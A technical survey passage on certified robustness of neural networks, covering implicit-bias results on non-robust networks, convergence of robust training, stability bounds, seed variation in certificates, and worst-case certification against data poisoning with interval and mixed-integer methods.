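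A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum under constraints, as a critical point does without constraints. Vardi notes that it need not be even a local minimum. The problem is to find the smallest parameters that give every example an output with the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the smallest parameters also give the most distant boundary, because the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)| divided by the length of the weights. In a network with a hidden layer, the smallest parameters may not give the most distant boundary.

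### A robust network that training misses

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the difference with d training inputs in d dimensions, all of length √d and perpendicular to one another. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks with one hidden neuron per example both label this data correctly:

f(x) = Σ yⱼ ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1)

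g(x) = Σ yⱼ ReLU(xⱼ·x/d)

At the input xᵢ, both networks output exactly yᵢ, because only neuron i is active. In f, the other neurons receive −1, and a perturbation of length r can change what any neuron receives by at most 2r/√d. No neuron switches on or off until r reaches √d/2, so the label doesn't change within that radius. In g, the other neurons receive 0, so an arbitrarily small perturbation in the right direction switches them on.

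When d = 10,000, the certified radius of f is 50, but a perturbation of length 2√2, or about 2.8, changes the sign of g's output at a positive example. The perturbation is the sum of the 5,000 negative examples, each multiplied by 4/d. Each negative neuron then outputs only 0.0004, but together they contribute −2, which lowers the output from 1 to −1. Yet g has half the weights of f and no constants, so its parameters are smaller and it is the better solution to the problem above.

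This pair only shows how the objective can favour a fragile network. The theorems cover more general data, with m inputs of length √d whose pairwise inner products are small compared with d. If these inner products are all at most qd in absolute value, for some q below 1, then some network like f labels every example correctly and withstands every perturbation of size up to (1 − q)√d/4.

The negative theorem describes what gradient flow finds instead. Suppose each class makes up at least a share c of the data. Then for any two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point there is a single vector z, with length of order

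√(d/(c²m))

such that subtracting z from any positive training example makes the network label it negative, and adding z to any negative example makes the network label it positive. The vector is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. With nearly perpendicular inputs and m proportional to d, its length stays bounded as d grows, while the robust network's radius grows as √d. With inputs drawn at random from the sphere and m close to √d, the length grows roughly as d^(1/4).

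The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which force the weights into each neuron to be a combination of training inputs:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ

Here vⱼ is the neuron's output weight, λᵢ ≥ 0 is the weight of example i, and sᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, indicates whether neuron j is active on example i. In the inner product of wⱼ with Σ yᵢxᵢ, each example contributes d through its product with itself, and its products with the other examples can cancel at most mp of this, where p is the largest inner product between two different inputs. If m is small enough, d − mp is positive and the full inner product has the same sign as vⱼ.

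Moving a positive example in the direction −z therefore never raises the input to a neuron with positive output weight and never lowers the input to a neuron with negative output weight. A further step shows that every example sits exactly at the margin, with an output of 1 or −1. The first part of the move brings every neuron with negative output weight at least to the point of switching on. The rest makes these neurons together subtract 2 more from the output, which takes it from 1 to −1 or below.

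Gradient flow makes no random draws, so the seed matters only through the initial parameters. The theorem holds at any width and for every initialization from which the loss goes to zero. Since z depends only on the data, the same attack works on all of these networks. Like a certificate, the theorem is a "for every" statement, but it covers seeds instead of perturbations and shows that, in the limit, no such seed yields a network that can be certified on these examples at a radius of ‖z‖ or more.

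### How far does the negative result reach?

The theorem requires

m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1))

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even if all the images were perpendicular, the limit would allow only 1,024 examples, and the training set has 50,000. An extension applies the limit only to the examples exactly at the margin, but it then guarantees the attack only on those examples.

Experiments suggest that the limit comes from the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random data in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, using five seeds per setting and up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 at the largest size. In the larger datasets, at least 92% of examples lay within 10% of the margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the labels of all of them. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. However, the data were synthetic and the training was unusual.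 The step size grew by 10% every 100 iterations, and training continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, long after ordinary training would have stopped.

Independence from the seed applies in the limit of training and may not hold if training stops earlier. According to Vardi, an analysis of certain linear networks found that if training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, the scale of the initial parameters affects which solution it has reached.

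The choice of algorithm also matters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin relative to a norm on the parameters, and a different norm gives a different KKT problem from the one in the theorem. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the convergence result to non-homogeneous networks. For these networks, the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem for a homogeneous counterpart that approximates the original network when the parameters are large. The attack z comes from the KKT conditions of a two-layer ReLU network, so neither extension by itself proves that larger networks are fragile.

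### When the same bias helps

A change of activation function can reverse the outcome. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study data in K tight clusters whose centres are perpendicular unit vectors. Some clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class, and the network is given the class labels but not the cluster labels. They compare two classifiers. The first adds an input's components along all the positive centres, does the same for the negative centres, applies ReLU to each sum and subtracts. The second applies ReLU to each component and raises the result to a power such as 3 before adding.

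Both classifiers are accurate on unaltered data. Suppose there are 50 clusters in each class and the input is a positive centre. An attacker subtracts 0.01 along every positive centre and adds 0.01 along every negative one, which moves the input a distance of 0.1. In the first classifier, the positive sum falls from 1 to 0.5 and the negative sum rises from 0 to 0.5, so any longer move in this direction flips the label. The second classifier cubes each term, so its positive sum is 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 and its negative sum is 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005. In general, with K clusters in total, the first classifier fails at a radius of about 1/√K, while the second withstands attacks up to about √2/2 ≈ 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres.

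In 2024, the claim that gradient flow finds these two classifiers was a conjecture supported by experiments. For ReLU, Min and Vidal credit Frei and colleagues with a proof that any limit of gradient flow is vulnerable at a radius of order 1/√K. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that, with a polynomial version of ReLU, gradient flow on clusters of this kind finds a classifier with the largest ℓ2 robustness radius that any accurate classifier can have, without training on adversarial examples. The guarantee depends on the geometry of the clusters, and the activation was designed for that geometry.

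Even when the bias favours the most robust solution, training may take a long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The ideal boundary is at 0, which gives both points a radius of 1. They prove that gradient descent converges to it, but that for almost every initialization the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln t. Solving their update rule for large t gives a distance of about

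C/ln(ηt)

where C depends on the initial parameters. If C = 1, the distance is 0.1 when ηt is about 22,000, and halving it to 0.05 takes ηt to 485 million.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow and argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better. The example is less discouraging for someone who wants a certificate, since the radius is already 0.9 out of a possible 1 at ηt = 22,000. But because the rate is slow, the limit theorem alone cannot justify claiming a particular radius at a particular step.

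### Does robust training converge?

The training objective considered so far does not account for an attacker. Interval training and adversarial training include the perturbation set in the loss, so a proof that they reach a low loss also proves robustness on the training data.

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives such a proof for gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network. Training changes only the first layer, and the loss is the logistic loss of the lowest score that interval bounds allow. The theorem assumes conditions on the number of training examples n, the input dimension d, the tolerated failure probability δ, and λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that plays the role of the neural tangent kernel for the interval bounds.

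- The radius ε is at most of order δ²λ₀²/(d^2.5 n³), and also below a second limit that depends on the same quantities and on the size of the inputs.
- The width is large enough. For very small ε it must be of order d³n⁸/(δ²λ₀²).
- No two training inputs can become parallel under any allowed perturbation.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial parameters, training converges to zero robust training error, meaning that the interval lower bound on the correct label's score is positive for every training example. Interval propagation therefore certifies all of them without a stronger verifier, so certified accuracy and true robust accuracy on the training set are both 100%.

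The theorem's conditions are far from those used in practice. For 100 images of handwritten digits (d = 784), with δ = 0.1, λ₀ = 1 and the unstated constants set to 1, the first limit on the radius is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the required width is about 5 × 10²⁶. For comparison, a single brightness level is 0.004. The conditions are only sufficient, and interval training works at much larger radii with ordinary widths, so the theorem does not explain the method's success. In standard training, enough width always guarantees convergence, but here the proof fails above a certain radius however wide the network is. Wang, Shi and colleagues read this as a possible limitation of interval training itself.

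Adversarial training is harder to prove theorems about because the attack inside the training loop may miss the worst perturbation. Earlier proofs for wide networks assumed a perfect attack, or bounded only the loss under whatever attack the loop used. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) have the attack maximize −log(1 + exp(z)) instead of the usual loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the score times the true label. They prove that projected gradient descent then finds a nearly optimal perturbation whenever some perturbation makes the network wrong by a sufficient margin.

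Their theorem for the whole procedure covers two-layer networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. It holds for any width and any bounded initialization. What it needs instead is simple data: some linear boundary must separate the classes with a margin γ larger than the radius ε. For a linear network, SGD finds parameters with an expected robust error of at most 2ρ within

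128(R + ε)²/((γ − ε)²ρ²)

steps, where R is the largest input length. Robust error is the probability that a new example has some perturbation within ε that makes the label wrong. For nonlinear networks the theorem counts only perturbations that make the network wrong by a set margin, which can be as small as one likes if the output weights are small enough.

With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and a target of 2% robust error, the bound is 128 million steps with no attacker, 564 million at ε = 0.05, and 15 billion at ε = 0.09, which is close to the margin. The guarantee holds on average over the random training examples, so by Markov's inequality a single run has a robust error above 20% with probability at most one in ten. It also ensures only that some step of the run has these parameters, without identifying which.

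Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that linearly separable data doesn't require a neural network. Their result is valuable because it proves that an ordinary attack and ordinary SGD, used together, reach a robust solution in a case where one clearly exists.

### From training examples to new inputs

The theorem for interval training covers only the examples in the training set, whereas Mianjy and Arora's covers new ones, since every step draws a fresh example. Practitioners reuse a fixed dataset, so they need to know how far apart the two errors can be:

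robust test loss = robust training loss + robust generalization gap

A convergence theorem can bound the first term on the right. In adversarial training, the second term is often the larger problem. The robust training loss keeps falling while robustness on test images gets worse, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

Stability analysis bounds the generalization gap in terms of how much one training example can influence the result. Zhao gives the strictest definition, uniform stability, which requires that models trained on any two datasets differing in one example have losses that differ by at most some γ at every test point. The expected gap is then also at most γ. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, get the same kind of bound on the expected gap from a milder definition that averages over datasets, the replaced example and the algorithm's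 random choices.

The proofs compare two training runs with the same starting parameters and data order, on datasets that differ in one example, and bound how far the parameters drift apart. Without an attacker, the drift begins only when the runs reach the differing example. An attacker adds a second source of drift at every step, because two networks with nearly equal parameters can have different worst perturbations of the same image. Their gradients can therefore differ by up to 2εM, where M limits how fast the gradient changes with the input.

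For convex losses, a constant step size η and T steps within one pass over n examples, a bound by Xiao and colleagues, as Wang, Liu and Gao restate it, is of order

2εMηLT + ηL²T/n

where L is the largest length of a gradient. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. With ε = 8/255, η = 0.01, L = M = 1 and a full pass over 50,000 examples, the second term is 0.01 and the first is 31. Random guessing among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so the bound is vacuous. The newer bound replaces the second term with one that reflects the noise in the gradients and the quality of the starting point, but it keeps the first.

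An older bound by Xing and colleagues, of order ηL²√T + ηL²T/n, comes to about 2.2 for the same values. It contains no ε, so it cannot explain why robust overfitting worsens as the attacker gets stronger. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) find the same growth with ε and the number of steps when several computers train together by exchanging parameters with their neighbours. Their theory also assumes convex losses, and their experiments use logistic regression. These analyses describe the trend well, but their numbers do not certify anything about a deep network.

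A theorem can avoid the problem by assuming more about the data. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that, under its model of the data, adversarial training drives both robust training and robust test error towards zero if the dataset contains no examples that the paper classes as unlearnable. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) instead builds on algorithmic stability and worst-case bounds computed during training.

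### From one seed to the next

A certificate for one trained network guarantees nothing about the network another seed would produce. In the threshold example, the certified radius at x = 1.8 is 1.8 − θ. After a long run, θ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.16 across seeds, so the radius has a mean of 0.8 and the same standard deviation, and lies between about 0.48 and 1.12 for roughly 95% of seeds. If one run ends at θ = 1, its certificate is valid for every ε below 0.8. About half of the other seeds give a θ above 1, so their radius is below 0.8 and the same claim is false for them.

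The most recent measurements for neural networks come from Le and Cao. The table lists their MNIST result at a radius of 0.007 alongside their results at other radii and on the Mars images. Each row summarises ten seeds.

| Dataset and measure | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 99.468 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, certified at radius 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST, certified at radius 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
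| MNIST, certified at radius 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars, clean accuracy | at least 84 | 0.198 |
| Mars, certified at radius 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars, certified at radius 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

When most images have their limit near the radius being tested, moderate differences in that limit between seeds produce very large differences in certified accuracy, which helps explain the MNIST spread. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in radius. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of about 0.001 in the radius at which the proofs stop succeeding, or 14% of 0.007. The corresponding figure in the threshold example is 20%.

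Le and Cao go further, arguing that seed variation makes many reported gains in certified robustness unconvincing. They list 11 papers whose largest reported improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, none with confidence intervals. Their own networks are a questionable basis for judging gains of this size, because they had ordinary training, and verifiers often fail on such networks even where no attack succeeds. Part of the variation between seeds may reflect how easy the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are.

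Methods that train for certification seem to vary much less. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of these methods, trained each one with three random seeds and found that most of its improvements over earlier published values exceeded three standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 28.9 points, those improvements would have to exceed about 87 points. However, three seeds give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be about six times the estimate at the 95% confidence level. The request for confidence intervals is therefore reasonable, even if the comparison used to support it is flawed.

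Clean accuracy varies far less than certified robustness. Le and Cao cite a study by Picard in which the accuracy of 50 networks trained on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, with half a point between the best and the worst. Le and Cao's own best and worst MNIST networks differed by 83 points in certified robustness.

Accuracy under attack can vary with both the training seed and the attack's own seed. *RobustBench* (2020) tested only the attack's seed, repeating its standard attack with four seeds on each of four trained models, and found very small fluctuations. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) gives a hint about the training seed. It compared networks that differed only in their initial weights and found that they had similar accuracy and similar resistance to attack overall, but that the same attack found adversarial examples in different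 directions for each network.

This scatter is compatible with Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir's result that a single perturbation defeats every network. Their theorem shows that one shared direction works, but that direction may not be the shortest or the one an attack finds first. Because of the scatter, a list of inputs that fool one network gives a defender a poor test of the next.

Since each certificate applies to an individual network, a developer might train ten, certify each and deploy the best. Its certificate would still be valid, but Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed on the test data. To check whether a seed that does well on some images also does well on others, they split the 100 images into two halves and compared the certified counts. Across the MNIST networks, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 at every radius, so some networks really were better than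 others. On the Mars images, it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. Selection is therefore reasonable if the developer picks the network on one set of images and reports the certified accuracy on another.

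## Can worst-case bounds be computed over training itself?

A verifier can track the effects of an attacker's changes to the training data through every step of training, but so far only for small models, short runs and the last layers of larger networks. Bounds that take seconds to compute become looser as training goes on, and the tightest bounds took nearly an hour to compute for a model with ten parameters.

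In the threshold example, suppose an attacker can move each of the four training points by up to 0.1, while the order of the draws stays the same. Each step replaces θ with 0.9θ + 0.1z, so the attacker gets the highest final threshold by raising every point and the lowest by lowering every point. If w is the gap between these two thresholds, one step turns it into 0.9w + 0.02. Both runs start from the same θ, so after T steps the gap is

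w = 0.2(1 − 0.9ᵀ)

which never exceeds 0.2. If the clean run ends at θ = 1 after 50 steps, every dataset the attacker can make gives a threshold between 0.9 and 1.1, and the test point x = 1.8 keeps its positive label. There is even room for an attack on the input as well, since lowering x to 1.7 still leaves a score of at least 0.6.

### Enclosing the reachable parameters

The range from 0.9 to 1.1 is the reachable parameter set, which contains all final parameters that training could produce from any dataset in the perturbation set. For a neural network, this set has no simple description. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which encloses the set in a box Θ by computing a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The box may contain parameters that no allowed dataset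 produces, but it leaves none out, so

worst result over all allowed datasets ≤ worst result over all θ in Θ

The left-hand side requires a search over datasets, while the right-hand side is close to an ordinary test-time problem, except that the weights also have intervals. If the lower limit on one label's score is above the upper limits on all the others, no allowed dataset can change the prediction. Sosnin and colleagues call such a prediction certified stable, and certified correct if the label is also right.

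Certified accuracy is then the share of test examples with certified correct predictions. It tends to be pessimistic because each test example is certified against the dataset that is worst for that example, whereas a real attacker has to choose one dataset for all of them.

The attacker can alter up to n training examples by changing them within a bound, removing them, or replacing them with arbitrary points. A bounded change can also alter the label, up to a separate limit that may be large enough to flip it.

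### One training step with intervals

AGT starts with a box of zero width at the initial parameters and repeats four calculations at every step.

1. **Forward bounds.** AGT computes intervals for the network's outputs on each example. This works as it does for a trained network, but with an interval for every weight. If a weight lies in [1.9, 2.1] and the value it multiplies lies in [0.4, 0.6], the product lies in [0.76, 1.26].
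2. **Gradient bounds.** Working backwards from the loss, it finds an interval for each example's gradient. If a ReLU's input could have either sign, its slope could be 0 or 1, so the slope gets the interval [0, 1].
3. **Aggregation.** It combines these intervals into limits g_L and g_U on the average gradient of the batch, allowing for up to n altered examples.
4. **Parameter update.** It changes the lower limit on each parameter to θ_L − ηg_U and the upper limit to θ_U − ηg_L.

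The third calculation depends on the type of attack. Suppose a batch has four examples, whose gradients for one parameter are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the attacker can alter one example. After the first altered batch, these gradients would be intervals, but exact numbers keep the arithmetic short. Suppose also that a bounded attack can change these gradients by at most 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively.

| Attack on one example | Lowest average gradient | Highest average gradient |
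|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Bounded change | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Removal | 2 | 3.67 |
| Substitution, with gradients clipped at ±10 | −1 | 5.25 |

For removal, the extremes come from deleting the largest or the smallest gradient. For substitution, the attacker also adds the most extreme gradient that clipping allows.

Two simplifications make the box larger than necessary. AGT picks the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to alter the same examples for all of them. It also allows n altered examples in every batch, so with 100 batches the bounds cover attacks on up to 100n examples, even if the attacker can alter only n in total. Both simplifications keep the bounds sound and the method fast. Sosnin and colleagues report that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as standard training.

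Bounding the effect of substituted examples requires gradient clipping, because an arbitrary example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. If an attacker replaces one point in the threshold example with 1,000,000, the first draw of that point moves θ by about 100,000. AGT clips every component of every example's gradient to the range from −κ to κ. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, no draw can move θ by more than 0.1.

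Even with clipping, an attacker who replaces the 0 in the dataset with the enormous value can raise the long-run average of θ from 1 to about 1.67. Clipping also changes training on clean data, since the first draw of 2 from θ = 0 now moves the threshold by 0.1 instead of 0.2. The certificate is valid only if the developer trains with the same clipping.

### The same run on different data

AGT's certificates hold only if the clean run and every poisoned run share the same data order, initial parameters and hyperparameters (settings such as the step size). The attacker may know all of these in advance but cannot influence them.

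Each seed therefore needs its own certificate. In the threshold example, the range of reachable thresholds has the same width for every order of draws, but it is centred on the clean run's final threshold. If another seed gives a clean threshold of 1.75, the reachable range is 1.65 to 1.85, and the label of x = 1.8 is no longer certified.

For removal, AGT's fixed-order condition means that a deleted example must leave a gap in its batch and every other example must keep its place. A developer who deletes a record and shuffles the remaining data with the same seed will usually get a different order throughout, so the certificate does not cover the new run. Sosnin and colleagues propose that a company with pending requests to delete personal data could keep its model online if each prediction is certified stable under removal, because retraining would give the same answer. This is true only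 if the retraining code preserves the original positions.

Hyperparameter tuning can also invalidate a certificate. If a developer chooses the step size or the stopping time using results on data the attacker has altered, the attacker can influence those choices.

### Why the box keeps growing

Interval arithmetic does much worse on the threshold example than the exact calculation. The gradient is θ − z. If θ has an interval of width w and z has one of width 0.2, the gradient gets an interval of width w + 0.2. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from θ adds the widths, so one step gives

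w + 0.1(w + 0.2) = 1.1w + 0.02

and after T steps the width is

0.2(1.1ᵀ − 1)

At T = 50 the computed width is about 23, while the true width is about 0.2. If the clean run ends at θ = 1, the computed range is −10.6 to 12.6, and x = 1.8 cannot be certified from step 24 onwards.

This happens because θ occurs twice in the update θ − 0.1(θ − z). A high threshold has a high gradient, which pulls it back down. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated, so it combines the highest threshold with the gradient of the lowest one. It made the same error once on the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1, but in training the error compounds at every step.

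*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) proves that parameter intervals can never shrink under this arithmetic, because each update adds η times the width of the gradient interval. It also shows that the usual convergence argument fails once the intervals contain the minimum, since the computed gradient could then point either way. The paper concludes that training should use few steps and small step sizes.

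Small steps help only if the number of steps doesn't rise to compensate. In the threshold example, 50 steps at η = 0.01 give a width of 0.13, but θ covers only about 40% of the distance to the minimum. Taking 500 steps at η = 0.01 moves θ about as far as 50 steps at η = 0.1, but the width is 28.8, slightly worse than with the larger steps.

For a quadratic loss with curvature a, each step multiplies the interval width by 1 + ηa. Full-batch training often raises the largest curvature to about 2/η, where this factor is 3. Over 20 steps, the width then grows by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Real losses are not quadratic, but this calculation suggests that plain intervals are poorly suited to the way large networks usually train.

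Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Larger batches help because n altered examples then make up a smaller share of each average. Wider and deeper networks give looser bounds. Still, on a regression task with household electricity data, the error bounds for a network with 50 hidden neurons were non-vacuous even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example.

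### Keeping track of the dependence

For the threshold, rewriting the expression as 0.9θ + 0.1z solves the problem, because θ then appears only once and so interval arithmetic gives the exact width. A network's gradient depends on its parameters in a much more complicated way, so no simple rewriting is available. A mixed-integer program can preserve the dependence because it uses the same variable for a parameter everywhere it occurs.

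In their 2025 work, Sosnin and colleagues write an entire training run as one such program. Each ReLU has a variable that is 0 or 1, as in the verification of a trained network. The weights are now unknown as well, so each layer multiplies one unknown by another and the constraints become quadratic. For a bounded attack on the inputs, another variable sᵢ is 1 if the attacker alters example i and 0 otherwise, with

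s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ n and xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ

where N is the number of examples and x̃ᵢ is the altered input. The same sᵢ applies at every step and to every parameter, which removes both of the simplifications in AGT's aggregation. A solver then finds the lowest and highest possible final value of each parameter.

The test used half-moons, a synthetic dataset of 128 training points in which two classes form interlocking crescents. The classifier had ten parameters, and the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals after 14 batches. Some versions solve the program for a few batches at a time and pass a box from one group to the next.

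| Method | Batches per program | Total width | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 14 | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact constraints | 1 | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact constraints | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| Mixed-integer linear relaxation | 14 | 16.6 | 9,020 |
| Exact constraints | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The linear relaxation lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, so the attacker can half-flip two labels, and it replaces each product of unknowns with linear bounds. It covers the whole run but improves on intervals by less than 40%. Exact constraints on one batch at a time do about as well. Only the methods that keep the choices discrete and cover all 14 batches together bring the width below 20.

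The program for the whole run also took much less time than the one for five batches at a time, which needed 15 hours. This is probably because a loose box at the start of each group makes the later problems harder, so many of them reach the one-hour limit per problem. At that limit the solver still returns a valid bound, but not the best one.

Because the attacker could flip only one of 128 labels, the researchers could check the result by retraining the model on every possible dataset. For every parameter, some label flip reached the computed limit, so the limits were exact. In an example this small, retraining may also be faster than the solver. If a normal training run takes no longer than the interval method's 2.2 seconds, all 128 retrainings take less than five minutes, compared with 54 minutes for the exact program. The solver becomes valuable when retraining on every possible dataset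 is impossible. Choosing five labels to flip gives 265 million datasets, and bounded changes to the inputs give infinitely many.

### From one exact step to an exact run

Several related methods differ mainly in where they approximate. FullCert uses intervals throughout and lets the attacker slightly change every training input and the test input. Without pretraining, Lorenz and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 60% on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, where guessing gives 50%. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.0001, which is about a fortieth of one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Pretraining on 100 clean examples raised certified accuracy because the model then needed less training on data that the attacker could alter.

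*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) solves each training step exactly and passes a box of parameters to the next. A model with m parameters requires 2m optimization problems per step, one for each lower limit and one for each upper limit. Each problem treats both occurrences of θ in the update as the same variable, so the intervals can shrink. In the threshold example, this method would give the true width of 0.2(1 − 0.9ᵀ), because a box with one parameter is an interval and loses nothing between steps. With several parameters, the box still includes parameter combinations that no dataset produces.

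On a version of the half-moons dataset in which the attacker could change every feature by up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert had a certified accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 71.5% for FullCert and 69.0% for AGT. At a limit of 0.0001, all three were between 83% and 84%, so MIBP-Cert's extra precision made little difference. At that smaller limit, one pass over the data for a network with 102 parameters took 19 seconds with MIBP-Cert and 0.01 seconds with FullCert.

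Lorenz and colleagues also claim that MIBP-Cert varies much less between seeds, but their published standard deviations are hard to interpret. They report a standard deviation of 0.05 for a mean accuracy of 83.3%. This cannot be in percentage points, because the test set has 200 examples, so each accuracy is a multiple of 0.5%, and accuracies with this mean must have a standard deviation of at least 0.2 percentage points. If 0.05 is a fraction, it means 5 percentage points, which is more than the 3.6 they list for FullCert at the same limit.

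The more general constraints are also useful when there is no attacker. For example, a survey of 714 adults over 50 contains missing answers and possibly optimistic ones, which MIBP-Cert can treat as unknown values within stated limits. A model trained on the survey predicts how often a person visits a doctor. When the researchers let every missing answer in the training data take any valid value, predictions for 68 of the 71 people in the test set provably stayed the same. When they instead allowed reported mental health to be one level too high, 65 predictions provably stayed the same. This is evidence that the predictions are stable, but the model was right for only about 56% of people to begin with.

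*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the final test into the same program as the whole training run. This removes the last source of looseness in the half-moons experiment, where each parameter's limits were exact but the box still combined the highest value of one parameter with the lowest of another, even if no single label flip produced both. The solver now directly maximises the attacker's objective, such as the number of test errors. The method is sound and complete, so if it runs to the end, it returns either a proof or a dataset that defeats the model.

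Completeness requires a lot of computation, and the demonstrations use small linear models. The number of 0-or-1 variables grows with the product of the number of neurons, the batch size and the number of steps. A network with 50 hidden neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about 5 million of them. The constraints must also represent the loss exactly. They can do this for the hinge loss, which is made of straight lines, but not for the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use.

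| Method | Where the bounds loosen | Attacker | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT with intervals | At every operation | Alters up to n examples per batch | Small networks and the last layers of image networks |
| FullCert | At every operation | Slightly changes every training input and the test input | Small networks |
| MIBP-Cert | Between training steps | Makes any change that the constraints can express | Networks with 20 neurons per layer |
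| Exact method of 2026 | Nowhere | Alters up to n examples in the dataset | Small linear models |

All four assume a fixed seed, so the exact method is complete only for one order of the data and one set of initial parameters.

### Avoiding the analysis of training

Partition aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, produces poisoning certificates without tracking parameters. It uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of several parts. It then trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every prediction. Flipping one label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

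Suppose 3,000 models vote and the winning label leads the runner-up by 1,900 votes to 700. In the worst case, each flipped training label moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 1,200 by two, so no set of 599 flips can change the result. Replacing an example may affect two parts, the one it leaves and the one its replacement joins, so the certificate covers about half as many replacements.

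The proof assumes nothing about how an affected model behaves. Its parameters can change completely, and training can run for any length of time. But the unaffected models must come out the same as before, so their seeds must also stay fixed.

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with published results for partition aggregation on MNIST under label flips. The ensemble of 3,000 models had higher certified accuracy at every number of flips they considered, but it took about 20 hours to train, while AGT took a few seconds on one model. The comparison is uneven. The researchers first reduced each image to 32 features because AGT handles problems with many classes badly, and each model in the ensemble was larger than theirs.

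With 60,000 training images, each model in the ensemble is trained on only about 20. That can work for handwritten digits, but harder tasks may need far more data per model. Partition aggregation certifies an ensemble, so it suits a developer who is free to deploy one, whereas AGT analyses a single model trained in the ordinary way, apart from the clipping that substitution requires.

### Fine-tuning on untrusted data

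AGT is most practical when a developer trusts most of a model and wants to adapt the rest with data from a less reliable source. The trusted layers stay fixed, so only the intervals for the remaining layers can grow.

Sosnin and colleagues tried this with retinal scans. They trained a network to separate normal from abnormal scans but left out the rarest abnormality, deposits called drusen. They then added scans with drusen and retrained only the last layer, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. They assumed an attacker could alter some of these new scans or their labels.

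While certified accuracy stays above the original model's accuracy, the developer has a proof that fine-tuning improves accuracy on the test scans, whatever the attacker does within the limits. With wrong labels alone, this remained true up to about 600 mislabelled scans per batch, or 20% of those with drusen. With altered images alone, certified accuracy fell to the original model's level at about 500 altered scans and a change of 0.02 per pixel.

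Backdoor attacks were harder to certify. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains a hidden trigger into the model and later adds it to an input, so the proof has to cover changes to both the training data and the test image. Even with no poisoned training data, certified accuracy on changed test images fell below 50% at a change of 0.009 per pixel. Most of the weakness at test time therefore did not come from poisoning, although a tighter verifier might recover some of the lost accuracy.

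### Repeatable runs and larger models

The fixed-run assumption can fail even when a developer fixes every seed. A graphics processor performs many additions in parallel, and their order can vary between runs. Rounding makes the sum depend on that order, so the gradients can differ slightly, and two runs with identical data and settings may end with different parameters.

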